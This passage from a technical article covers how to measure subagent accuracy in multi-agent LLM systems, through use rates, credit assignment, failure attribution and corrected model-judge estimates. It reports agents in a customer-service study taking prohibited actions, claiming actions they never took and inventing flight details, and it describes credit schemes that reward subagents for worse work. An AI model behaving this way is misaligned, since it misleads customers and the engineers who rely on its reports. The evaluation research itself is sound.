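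Weighting corrects for reports that the orchestrator overlooked, but not for its errors of judgement. Joachims and colleagues prove that mistaken clicks still leave the best ranking system in first place on average, provided that relevant pages get clicked more often than irrelevant ones and that both rates are the same throughout. Applied to the selection example, this means that more accurate subagents will have higher use rates if the orchestrator uses 90% of every subagent's true claims and 60% of every subagent's false ones. The differences in use will be much smaller than the differences in accuracy, though:

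| Subagent | Accuracy | True claims used | False claims used | All claims used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 90% | 60% | 88.5% |
| Average | 80% | 90% | 60% | 84.0% |
| Persuasive | 70% | 90% | 90% | 90.0% |

The careful subagent is 15 percentage points more accurate than the average one, but its claims are used only 4.5 points more often. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the engineer would need records of use for about 900 claims from each subagent, compared with about 70 from each if the engineer checked the claims directly. Using the records may still be less work, since collecting them takes no extra work.

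The persuasive subagent is the least accurate of the three but has the highest use rate, because its false claims are as convincing as its true ones. Ranking the subagents by use rate therefore gives the wrong order, and more data would only make that order look more certain. The echo described earlier, which repeats the orchestrator's own answers, also has a higher use rate than its accuracy justifies.

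### Why the chosen result looks better than it is

Orchestrators often ask several subagents for the same thing and use the output that scores highest. That score will be too high on average, even if the judge has no bias towards any output. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where managers who choose the project with the highest estimated value tend to be disappointed.

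Suppose five outputs all deserve 70 points, and a judge's scores vary randomly around that with a standard deviation of 5. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the five probably belongs to an output that the judge happened to overrate. It will average about 75.8, because the best of five equally good options is overrated by 1.16 standard deviations. The overrating grows with the number of options:

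| Equally good options | Average overrating of the best-scored one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |

Increasing the number of subagents from three to ten will raise the average score of the chosen output by about 0.7 standard deviations, even if the outputs are no better.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves this by comparing the chosen output with the one that is truly best. The chosen output scores at least as high as the best one, and its true value is at most as high, so its score minus its true value is at least as large. Because the scores are unbiased, this difference averages zero for the best output, and therefore zero or more for the chosen one.

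The overrating shrinks when the options really differ, because the judge is then more likely to pick the best one for good reasons. It shrinks more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an overrating of 0.54, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. The best option gets the highest score 73% of the time in that case.

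Choosing the highest score also adds less error when the judge's errors affect all the scores equally. If a judge overrates every output on one task and underrates every output on another, choosing the highest score on each task adds no further error, though the scores can still be wrong.

Choosing the highest-scoring output is still reasonable when all the scores are equally noisy. The problem comes when the orchestrator records the winning score as a measure of the subagent's quality. One remedy is to score the chosen output again and record only the second score. This removes the error that varies between scorings, but a judge that always overrates confident prose will do so again.

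Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayes' rule to combine each score with what one expected beforehand. If outputs average 70 and their true quality varies as much as the judge's random error, a score of 80 should count as 75 (assuming both follow a normal distribution). Ben-Haim asks where such distributions are supposed to come from. An engineer can estimate them from past outputs that people have checked, but there may be no such outputs for a new kind of task.

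### When use decides a subagent's reputation

The errors described so far affect only what an engineer believes about the subagents. If the system also uses these records to assign tasks, early luck can permanently skew which subagents get them.

Suppose two subagents are equally accurate, and the orchestrator uses 84% of each one's results. It gives each of them one task, then always picks the subagent with the higher use rate. About 27% of the time, it will use only one of the first two results. The subagent whose result wasn't used then has a use rate of 0% and never gets another task, because the other's rate will always be above 0%.

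Choosing at random in proportion to past use is less extreme but has a similar problem. Suppose two equally good subagents each start with one point, gain a point whenever the orchestrator uses their result, and get new tasks in proportion to their points. This is a version of the Pólya urn. In the long run, either one's share of the tasks is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Half the time, one of them ends up with more than three-quarters of the work, and its long record of use will seem to justify that share.

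Ebrahimi and colleagues built a reputation system that relies on more than use. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, each agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5, which the system updates after every question:

new credibility = old credibility × (1 + learning rate × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 to 1 and depends on the quality of the final answer. The contribution measures how much the agent affected that answer. Influential agents therefore lose credibility when the answer is bad, whereas they would gain it under a simple count of uses.

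In the main experiments, three of the five agents on each team were told to introduce subtle errors. On GSM8K, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a team of Qwen2.5-7B agents from 65% to 75.5%. Accuracy also rose for most other combinations of model, task and team structure, though it fell by 7 points for one. The models were small, and deliberately bad agents are probably easier to identify than honest ones that are sometimes wrong.

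The formula still doesn't change an agent's credibility when the agent is ignored and its contribution is zero, even if its answer was right and the team's was wrong. An agent with low credibility also has less influence on the next answer, so it has fewer chances to recover. Because the reward depends on the final answer, an agent can gain credibility for a mistake that did no harm.

These experiments don't test whether use is a sign of accuracy, because the scores depend on the reward as well as on influence. A direct test would check used and unused results against a reference and compare how often each group is accurate. Finding out whether a result helped would also require comparing the final answer with what the system would have produced without it. Only one of the 84 works in Zhang's survey of reinforcement learning for multi-agent systems explicitly estimates the effect of individual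 messages in this way. Zhang selected the works by hand and warns against applying such counts to the whole field.

### When used results enter memory or training

After using results, an orchestrator may also save them for later tasks. In the selection example, its memory would then contain 720 true claims and 120 false ones. If it judges new reports partly by whether they fit its memory, a false entry can lead it to reject a correct report and accept the same mistake from another subagent.

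Each later use also makes the entry look more reliable. If the orchestrator accepts a wrong date once and reads it from memory in four later tasks, the records show five uses but only one judgement, made the first time. The memory should therefore store each entry's original source and the date of its last real check, and should not count rereading as confirmation.

Training subagents on their used results is better justified, since 14.3% of used claims are false, compared with 20% of all claims. Suppose each round of training made the next subagents produce the same proportions of true and false claims as the orchestrator had used. If the orchestrator kept using 90% of true claims and 60% of false ones, accuracy would rise from 80% to 85.7% after the first round, then to 90% and 93.1% after the next two.

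But the second rate probably won't stay at 60%, because the errors that survive are the ones the orchestrator can't detect. Suppose half of the 200 false claims are obvious, and the orchestrator uses 20% of them. The other half are subtle, and it uses them all. That gives the same 120 used false claims as before, but the later rounds are very different:

| Round | Accuracy before selection | True claims used | False claims used | Likelihood ratio of use |
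|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 90% | 60.0% | 1.50 |
| 2 | 85.7% | 90% | 86.7% | 1.04 |
| 3 | 86.2% | 90% | 96.9% | 0.93 |

The first round removes most of the obvious errors. By the third, the orchestrator is more likely to use a false claim than a true one, so use is slight evidence of error, and the next generation's accuracy falls to 85.3%. Real training doesn't copy its examples this exactly, and an orchestrator might reject some subtle errors too. But the use rate rises from 84% to 91% over these three rounds, so an engineer who watched only that rate might conclude that the subagents were still improving.

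### When use is good evidence

The fact that a result was used can be useful evidence of its accuracy only if the orchestrator leaves a reasonable share of results unused. If 800 of 1,000 claims are true and the orchestrator uses 980, at most 81.6% of the used claims are true, compared with 80% of all claims. That maximum is reached only if all 20 unused claims are false. An engineer can calculate this limit from the use rate and a rough estimate of accuracy before checking any claims.

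If the orchestrator recorded why it didn't use each result, with reasons such as "a source contradicts this", "duplicate", "off topic" and "arrived too late", redundant results would not count against a subagent. The orchestrator may get these reasons wrong, but software can confirm some of them, such as late arrival.

Use is most informative when it tests the result in a way that an inaccurate result would probably fail. For example, an orchestrator can test a division's sales figure by adding it to the figures for the company's other divisions and comparing the sum with the published total, because a wrong figure will usually make the sum wrong. Quoting the figure in the final answer doesn't test it. If 99% of true claims and 20% of false ones pass such a test, passing has a likelihood ratio of about 5. In the selection example, 85.7% of the 840 used claims are true. Among those that passed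 the test, the share would be 96.7%, assuming that the false claims the orchestrator uses are no more likely to pass than other false claims.

Some tests catch only certain errors. If a company says its board has nine members, a list of eight must be incomplete, but a list of nine may still include someone who left last year. A later step may also hide a failure. If a program skips records it can't read and carries on, a subagent's badly formatted file will seem to have worked.

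The system also has to trace each failure back to the result that caused it. In Yang and colleagues' study of coding agents, the rebuilt plugin hung as soon as the user tried to start it. A record of the installation alone would show only that the result was used, so the record must also include the failure to start if it is to be evidence about the agent's claim.

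## Does a correct final answer show that the subagents were right?

A record that the orchestrator used a subagent's result is more informative if it also includes whether the final answer was right. Engineers usually know this only for test tasks with known answers, or after a customer finds a mistake. By then it is too late to help the orchestrator with that answer, but engineers can still use the outcome to compare and train subagents.

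### What the outcome reveals about one subagent

Suppose a subagent is right 80% of the time. The final answer is right in 85% of runs when the subagent is right. It is still right in 45% of runs when the subagent is wrong, because the orchestrator sometimes catches the error or doesn't depend on the result. In 1,000 runs, that gives:

| | Subagent right | Subagent wrong | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
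| Final answer right | 680 | 90 | 770 |
| Final answer wrong | 120 | 110 | 230 |
| All runs | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

A correct final answer raises the probability that the subagent was right from 80% to 88.3% (a likelihood ratio of 0.85 divided by 0.45, or about 1.9). A wrong final answer lowers it from 80% to 52.2% (a likelihood ratio of 0.27), so the subagent is still slightly more likely to have been right than wrong. Trusting the subagent after every success would therefore miss 90 of its 200 errors, and blaming it for every failure would be a mistake in 120 of 230 cases.

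The strength of the signal depends on how the orchestrator combines the results. Suppose several subagents are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently:

| How the final answer depends on the subagents | One subagent right, if the answer is right | One subagent right, if the answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must be right | 100% | 77.6% |
| The majority of nine must be right | 80.7% | 42.5% |

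If the final answer is correct only when all ten subagents are right, a correct answer proves that they all were, but only about 11% of runs produce one. The orchestrator learns almost nothing about any one subagent from a failed run. If the final answer is decided by majority vote, the majority is right 98% of the time, so the orchestrator learns almost nothing about any one subagent from a correct answer.

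Success rates also greatly understate the difference between subagents. In the first example, a replacement that is right 95% of the time would raise the share of correct final answers only from 77% to 83%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, an engineer would need about 700 runs with each subagent, roughly ten times the number of direct checks given earlier. The comparison assumes both subagents get equally hard tasks.

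### Why Moonshot trained only the orchestrator

A correct final answer doesn't show that every subagent was right. Moonshot faced this problem when it trained its Kimi K2.5 model to direct subagents. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. If the reward depends on the final answer, training also reinforces subagents' mistakes when the run succeeds despite them, and discourages their good work when the run fails.

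Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) makes this point and gives it, along with unstable training, as a reason to train only the orchestrator. The subagents were fixed earlier versions of the model that did their subtasks but didn't learn from them. The orchestrator treated what they returned as information from its surroundings, much like a search result. Its reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating subagents) + λ₂ × (finished subtasks) + quality of the final answer

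The first part rewarded the orchestrator for creating subagents, because an orchestrator can get stuck doing everything itself. But this reward may lead it to create many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the second part rewarded the share of subtasks that the subagents finished.

A subagent can finish a subtask and still get it wrong. An orchestrator might also raise the finish rate by assigning easier subtasks. Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over the course of training, so by the end only the final answer counted.

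On broad search tasks, the trained system reached an F1 score of 79.0%, compared with 72.8% for a single agent. These scores measure the system as a whole and don't show how often its subagents were right. Freezing the subagents avoids having to decide which of them deserved credit.

### Running the task without a subagent

An engineer who does want to assign credit can run the task again without one subagent and compare the outcomes. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses this method to train subagents together with the planner that directs them:

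credit = score of the run − score of the same run without the subagent

A correct final answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, so a single comparison gives 1, 0 or −1. Subagents also earn a reward shared by the whole team and another for valid tool calls. A model trained this way averaged 32.6% on four sets of research questions, compared with 30.8% for a similar system that gave all its agents the same reward, though the two may have differed in other ways. The share of harmful subagents fell from 5.48% to 4.40%.

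This kind of credit depends on how well the orchestrator does alone. Suppose the orchestrator in the first example would be right in 70% of runs without the subagent. The subagent raises that to 77%, a contribution of 7 percentage points on average. A subagent that was right 62.5% of the time would contribute nothing, because it would spoil as many runs as it saved.

### Sharing credit with Shapley values

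Removing one subagent at a time gives odd results when two of them do the same work. Suppose an answer needs the name of an audit committee's chair and the year she took over. Subagents A and B both find the name, and C finds the year. Removing either A or B changes nothing because the other still has the name, so C gets all the credit, although the answer also needed the name.

The Shapley value, from game theory, deals with this by averaging each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join. The three subagents can join in six orders. C completes the answer in four of them, A in one (C, A, B) and B in one (C, B, A).

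| Subagent | Result | Credit by removal | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | True | 0 | 1/6 |
| B | True | 0 | 1/6 |
| C | True | 1 | 2/3 |

For n subagents, the value for subagent i is a weighted sum over every group S that doesn't include it:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the score the system gets with only the subagents in S. The values add up to the score of the full team, and a subagent that lowers the score can have a negative value.

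*Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) proposes using Shapley values as training rewards. The paper argues that a subagent which duplicates another's work earns almost nothing. That is true of credit by removal, but Shapley values give A and B a sixth each in the example above, and would give them half each if the answer needed only the name. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper leaves testing to later work.

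Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Ten subagents can form 1,024 groups, and the engineer would have to run the task for each, preferably several times. *Who Deserves the Reward?* names its method after Shapley values but approximates them with credit by removal, which takes less computation.

Other methods estimate contributions from a single run. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) argues that every rerun changes what later agents read, so the comparison no longer describes the original run. In its method, a language model traces each part of the final answer back to the statements that supported it, then the credit is divided among the agents that supplied or used those statements. If one agent finds a passage, a second rewrites it, and a third writes the answer directly from the original, the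 second gets no credit. In a medical system with three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every group of agents, and the two methods' rankings of the agents had a correlation of 0.814. The result still depends on the tracing model's judgement, and agents still get credit for a false statement if it supports the answer.

In *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a model as a judge to score each agent's messages, then divide the team's final score among the agents in proportion to the judge's scores. The agent the judge scores highest in a round therefore always gets the most credit for that round. The team's success can raise every agent's credit, but it can't correct the judge for ranking two agents in the wrong order.

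Credit can also give subagents bad incentives. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) prove in *It Pays to Brag?* that Shapley values depend only on how a result was actually produced, not on other ways of producing it. Suppose a subagent can either reuse a colleague's excellent list, for a final score of 1, or write a poor one itself, for a final score of 0.1. If all the value comes from the list, the subagent gets no credit for reusing the good one and 0.1 for writing the poor one. A subagent trained to maximise its own credit would therefore write the poor list.

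### Replacing one message with C3

In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) prove that removing an agent introduces a bias that more runs can't reduce, because later agents receive a blank they would not normally see. Their method, C3, keeps the agent but replaces a single message with others the agent might have written, and compares the original with these alternatives.

The engineer picks a point in a recorded run and has the agent write several alternative messages from the same context. The system returns to that point, inserts one of them, and lets the later agents finish the task. It does this several times for each alternative. The estimated value of message j is the average final score over its cⱼ continuations, and its credit is the difference from the other messages:

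Q̂ⱼ = (1/cⱼ) × Σ Rₘ

credit of message j = Q̂ⱼ − b₋ⱼ

Rₘ is the final score of one continuation, and b₋ⱼ is the average score over all continuations of the other messages. Suppose a subagent writes four versions of a report and the system continues each one four times. The first version leads to three correct answers, and the others lead to two, one and one. The first version's value is 0.75 and the average for the others is 4 out of 12, or about 0.33, so the first version's credit is the difference, about 0.42.

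C3 is unbiased only if the trace records everything that affects the rest of the run, including tool results, stored memories and the orchestrator's decisions about which agent acts next. The system may also redraw random parts, as long as it uses the right distribution. But if a subagent has cancelled a real flight, going back to an earlier point in the conversation won't restore the booking. Chen and colleagues give no guarantee for such cases.

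C3 was tested on mathematics problems with a small model, Qwen3-4B. In the simplest system, one agent wrote a plan and a second solved the problem. With four continuations per message, C3's ranking of alternative plans correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 new continuations. Two such reference rankings correlated at only 0.73 with each other, so C3 was close to the best measurable result. A critic, a model trained on the same runs to predict a message's value without rerunning anything, reached 0.29, and up to four times as much training data didn't close the gap.

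Agents trained with C3's credits solved 82.8% of MATH500 problems, compared with 74.5% for agents trained with one score for the whole run.

The estimates were much less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues split the four continuations of each opening message into two pairs and compared the message rankings from each pair. The correlation between the rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten, mainly because the first agent's alternative messages hardly differed in value in the longest chain. Based on the published variances, C3 would need roughly 100 continuations per message to rank them as reliably as two did in the shortest chain. C3's lack of bias is therefore little help to an engineer who can rerun a long chain only a few times.

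### When contribution and accuracy differ

Even a perfect estimate of what a result contributed would not show whether it was true. A true result can be useless or harmful, and a false one can help:

| Subagent's result | True? | Effect on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| A second report naming the right audit chair | Yes | None, because the orchestrator already has the name |
| Last year's correct sales, which the orchestrator mistakes for this year's | Yes | Makes it wrong |
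| "Nine directors", when there are ten and the question is whether there are more than eight | No | Makes it right, if the orchestrator would otherwise have guessed "no" |
| Sales of 45 million for a division that sold 40 million, while another subagent reports 55 million instead of 60 million | No | Leaves the total at the correct 100 million |

In the last case, the two errors cancel out. If C3 replaced the false 45 million with the true 40 million, the total would fall to 95 million and the final answer would be wrong, so the true figure would get less credit than the false one.

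C3's credit also depends on the alternatives. If a subtask is so easy that the subagent always gets it right, all the alternatives have about the same value, so each gets a credit near zero. The same would happen if they were all equally wrong.

Measuring contribution is still useful for deciding whether a subagent is worth its cost, or for training a team to get more final answers right. But an orchestrator that will reuse a claim in another task needs to establish whether the claim is true. "Nine directors" was enough to show that there were more than eight, but it is the wrong answer if someone asks for the exact number.

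### Successes with improper steps

A correct outcome can also hide faults in how an agent reached it. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied this in *Beyond Task Completion* using tau-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench customer-service tasks described earlier. A run normally counts as a success if it leaves the records in the right state. Cao and colleagues also required the agent to follow the company's rules, describe them correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions. GPT-5 judged whether each run met these six requirements, using the whole transcript, the rules and the expected result.

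| Agent | Retail: success | Retail: success without violations | Airline: success | Airline: success without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the successes involved at least one violation. In retail, Mistral scored higher than Kimi on ordinary success but lower once violations counted. GPT-5 sometimes took actions that the rules prohibited, or agreed to an action and never took it. Mistral often made up flight details or miscalculated refunds. A customer could therefore get false information even when the database was correct.

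The researchers inspected all 131 airline successes in which the judge had found a violation and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them. The judge therefore raised few false alarms, but this check didn't measure how many violations it missed. The researchers also found a few accidental successes, in which the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could act.

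The share of improper successes depends heavily on which rules count. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 (83%) of the 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score contained a violation. One frequent violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message, which may do no harm. Cao and colleagues also treat all violations as equally serious. Both studies tested single agents rather than subagents working for an orchestrator.

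### Finding the agent that caused a failure

When the final answer is wrong, an engineer can try to work out which agent was responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to fit, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the paper counts only the earliest. Its Who&When dataset contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems.

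Even people found the task hard. Three experts spent 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of them before they discussed the cases. The researchers then had GPT-4o search for the mistakes by reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the mistake. Averaged over all settings, the best method for each task identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the exact step 14.2% of the time.

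Newer models do much better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5 on the same failures, both step by step and with a graph of how the agents influenced one another. The table compares results for methods that didn't have the correct answer to the original question:

| Method | Generated systems: agent | Generated systems: step | Hand-crafted system: agent | Hand-crafted system: step |
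|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole log | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 26.0% | 15.3% | 32.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, step by step | 54.4% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 25.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, influence graph | 71.2% | 55.2% | 63.8% | 29.3% |

Much of the improvement came from the model, since the simple step-by-step method also improved a lot. The exact step is still hard to find in the hand-crafted system, whose logs have up to 130 steps, compared with at most ten in the generated systems' logs. An approximate location may be enough for a person who will read that part of the log anyway. In *DeFA* (2026), step-by-step searches found the exact step in 22% to 27% of cases but came within three steps in about 60%.

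Some of the measured accuracy may not reflect any understanding of the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) warns that the position of the labelled step can distort scores, so it measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. It also cites work arguing that many failures don't have a single cause. If two of ten subagents return wrong lists, Zhang and colleagues' rule attributes the failure only to the earlier one, which may just be the one that finished first if the subagents work in parallel.

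According to *ReCast* (2026), the creators of a larger collection, Who&When Pro, took successful runs, inserted an error into each, and kept those that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find almost all the errors in them. Planted errors may be easier to recognise than natural ones, so results on this collection could overstate how well the methods work on real failures.

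Engineers can trust these methods more for totals than for individual runs. In the hand-crafted system, all three of Zhang and colleagues' methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures, although they were often wrong about individual runs. Such totals can help an engineer decide which agent to improve first.

They can't replace a measurement of accuracy, though, because they cover only failed runs. In the example at the start of this section, 90 of the subagent's 200 errors occurred in runs with a correct final answer, so a search for the causes of failures would miss them.

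## How can limited checks measure how often subagents are wrong?

An engineer can measure the subagents' error rate without checking every output, as long as the sample they check is random. In an audit, software selects each output with a known probability, and someone compares the selected outputs with a source or other reference.

### Drawing the sample

The audit has to draw from everything the subagents returned, including results the orchestrator ignored, because checking only the used ones causes the partial verification bias described earlier. In the earlier example, the orchestrator used 840 of 1,000 claims and left 160 unused. Software might pick 100 of the used claims and 40 of the unused ones at random, with these results:

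| | Claims | Checked | Found true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 840 | 100 | 86 | 86% |
| Unused | 160 | 40 | 20 | 50% |

Each share then counts in proportion to the size of its group:

0.84 × 86% + 0.16 × 50% = 80.2%

In the example, 85.7% of used claims and 80% of all claims are actually true, so the estimate is close. Pooling the 140 checks would give 75.7%, which is too low because unused claims make up 29% of the sample but only 16% of all claims.

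The standard error, which is the typical distance between such an estimate and the truth, is

√(0.84² × 0.86 × 0.14 / 100 + 0.16² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 3.2 points

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 74% to 86%. A random sample of 140 from all 1,000 claims would have a standard error of 3.4 points, so splitting the sample hardly improves the overall estimate. Splitting mainly improves the estimate for the unused claims, since a plain random sample would include only about 22 of them. Even with 40 checks, the share of unused claims that are true could be from about 35% to 65%.

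The general formula weights each checked output by one divided by its chance of selection:

estimated accuracy = (1/N) × Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

Here N is the number of outputs, and the sum covers only the checked ones. The value yᵢ is 1 if output i is true and 0 if it is false, and πᵢ is the probability that the software would select that output. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. Each used claim had a 100 in 840 chance of selection, so each one found true counts as 8.4 claims. Each unused claim found true counts as 4. The total is about 802 true claims in 1,000.

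Weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection, such as rejected reports missing from the log. The formula also fails if someone picks outputs because they look suspicious, since nobody can say afterwards how likely each one was to be picked. Large weights make the estimate unstable, because one verdict on a claim with a 1% chance of selection counts as 100 verdicts.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate

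A model judge can score all 1,000 claims, but the share it passes isn't the share that is true. The check in the first example had a sensitivity of 95% and accepted 30% of false claims, so its specificity (the share of false claims it rejects) was 70%. Its pass rate is therefore

pass rate = 0.95 × accuracy + 0.30 × (1 − accuracy)

If the judge passes 82% of claims, solving for accuracy gives (0.82 − 0.30) / (0.95 − 0.30), or 80%. The general version is the Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

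accuracy = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, called Youden's J, measures how well the judge separates true claims from false ones. It is 0.65 here, on a scale where a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that passes true and false claims equally often scores 0.

The engineer has to measure the judge's two rates on claims with trusted labels, meaning verdicts that the engineer is willing to treat as the truth. If the engineer labels 200 of the 1,000 claims, about 40 of these will be false, so the estimate of the judge's 70% specificity will have a standard error of about 7 points. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes both this uncertainty and the uncertainty in the pass rate. Dividing by J magnifies both. In this example, the corrected estimate has a standard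 error of 3.7 points, while the share of the 200 labelled claims that are true has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the engineer would do better to report that share and ignore the judge.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction beats labels alone. A judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85% on each if half the outputs are correct, and about 89% if 80% are correct (calculated from their formula). None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

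### When the judge's error rates shift

An engineer can save more work by reusing rates measured on earlier tasks, but the formula's estimate will be wrong if those rates no longer apply. Suppose the new subagents make subtler errors, and the judge now accepts 50% of false claims instead of 30%. The judge will pass 86% of claims, and the formula with the old rates will give an estimated accuracy of 86%, although the true figure is still 80%.

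Comparisons between models can be further off. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but raw pass rates from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the Rogan-Gladen formula with one set of error rates for both models widened that false gap to 33 points (95% interval 19 to 49). The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

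An engineer who compares subagents running on different models should therefore measure the judge's rates separately for each model. Similar rates don't guarantee a sound comparison. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's J did not differ significantly between them, but the shared correction still showed Qwen clearly ahead. Fiedler recommends publishing J and its confidence interval for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

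### Combining many judge scores with few trusted labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, uses the trusted labels to measure the judge's average error directly:

accuracy = judge's pass rate on unlabelled claims + average of (label − judge's verdict) on labelled claims

Suppose the judge passes 656 of the 800 unlabelled claims, or 82%. If it also passes 164 of the 200 labelled claims, but only 160 of those 200 are true, it overstates accuracy by 2 points. Subtracting those 2 points from 82% gives an estimated accuracy of 80%. The engineer doesn't need to know the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

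A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

accuracy = share of labelled claims that are true + λ × (pass rate on unlabelled claims − pass rate on labelled claims)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best value here is about 0.56. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of each method, from which one can calculate the standard errors for the example:

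| Method, with 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled claims | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.7 points |
| Trusted labels alone | 2.8 points |
| PPI | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points |

PPI++ is as precise here as about 316 trusted labels without a judge.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit to this gain. However many outputs the judge scores, the labels can be worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the example ρ² is 0.46, so 200 labels can be worth at most about 369. If the judge's accuracy on the outputs is no higher than the evaluated model's accuracy on the task, the labels can at most double in value. In tests on two benchmarks, the limit was more than double only when leading models judged a much weaker one. Gains in earlier studies rarely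 exceeded 50%.

A judge can agree with most of the labels and still add nothing, as one that accepts everything does. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) suggests using a judge if ρ² is at least 0.4 and considers it too poor below 0.2. Arawjo's software gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels.

Results on real preference data are less encouraging than the example. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge which of two chatbot answers people preferred. There were 414 to 494 comparisons for each pair of chatbots, and the study used human labels for 10% of them. The 90% confidence intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. By the standard formula, the 41 to 49 human labels alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges probably added no precision, even with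 PPI++. Their J on this material was only 0.14 to 0.46. Using their verdicts without correction was worse still, because in some cases the resulting intervals never contained the true value.

Lee and colleagues point out that PPI gives a wrong estimate if the labelled outputs are more or less accurate than the rest, even when the judge's two rates stay the same. Rogan-Gladen doesn't have this weakness. If the labelled claims come from large companies and 95% of them are true, the judge will pass 91.75% of them and seem to understate accuracy by 3.25 points. Adding this to the 82% pass rate on the real work gives an estimate of about 85%, when the true accuracy is 80%. An engineer can avoid this error by drawing the labelled claims at random from the work they want to measure.

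The draw doesn't have to give every claim the same chance. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, combine PPI with inverse-probability weighting. Each claim contributes

G + (H − G) × ξ / π

where G is the judge's score, H is the trusted label, π is the claim's chance of selection, and ξ is 1 if the auditor checked it and 0 otherwise. If the judge passes a used claim and the auditor finds it false, the claim contributes 1 − 8.4, or −7.4. That is a strange value for one claim, but it also stands for similar claims that nobody checked. The average over all claims is right in expectation as long as every π is above zero.

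Angelopoulos and colleagues also calculate what share of outputs to label:

share to label = √[(cost of a judgement / cost of a label) × E / (V − E)]

For yes-or-no verdicts, E is the share the judge gets wrong, and V is the subagents' accuracy times their error rate. In the example, E is 0.10 and V is 0.16. If a label costs 50 times as much as a judgement, the engineer should label about 18% of the claims. When E is close to V or larger, it is best to label everything and drop the judge. If the judge's accuracy varies by kind of claim, it is more efficient to label more of the kinds it tends to get wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) warns that most methods of this kind assume a sampling rule that doesn't depend on earlier results. An engineer who keeps adjusting the rule needs one of the newer versions that allow it.

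### How many checks are enough

The number of checks needed depends mainly on how precise the estimate has to be. The table below shows the 95% margins of error for subagents that are right about 80% of the time. The last column assumes the judge from the example and an unlimited supply of judged claims.

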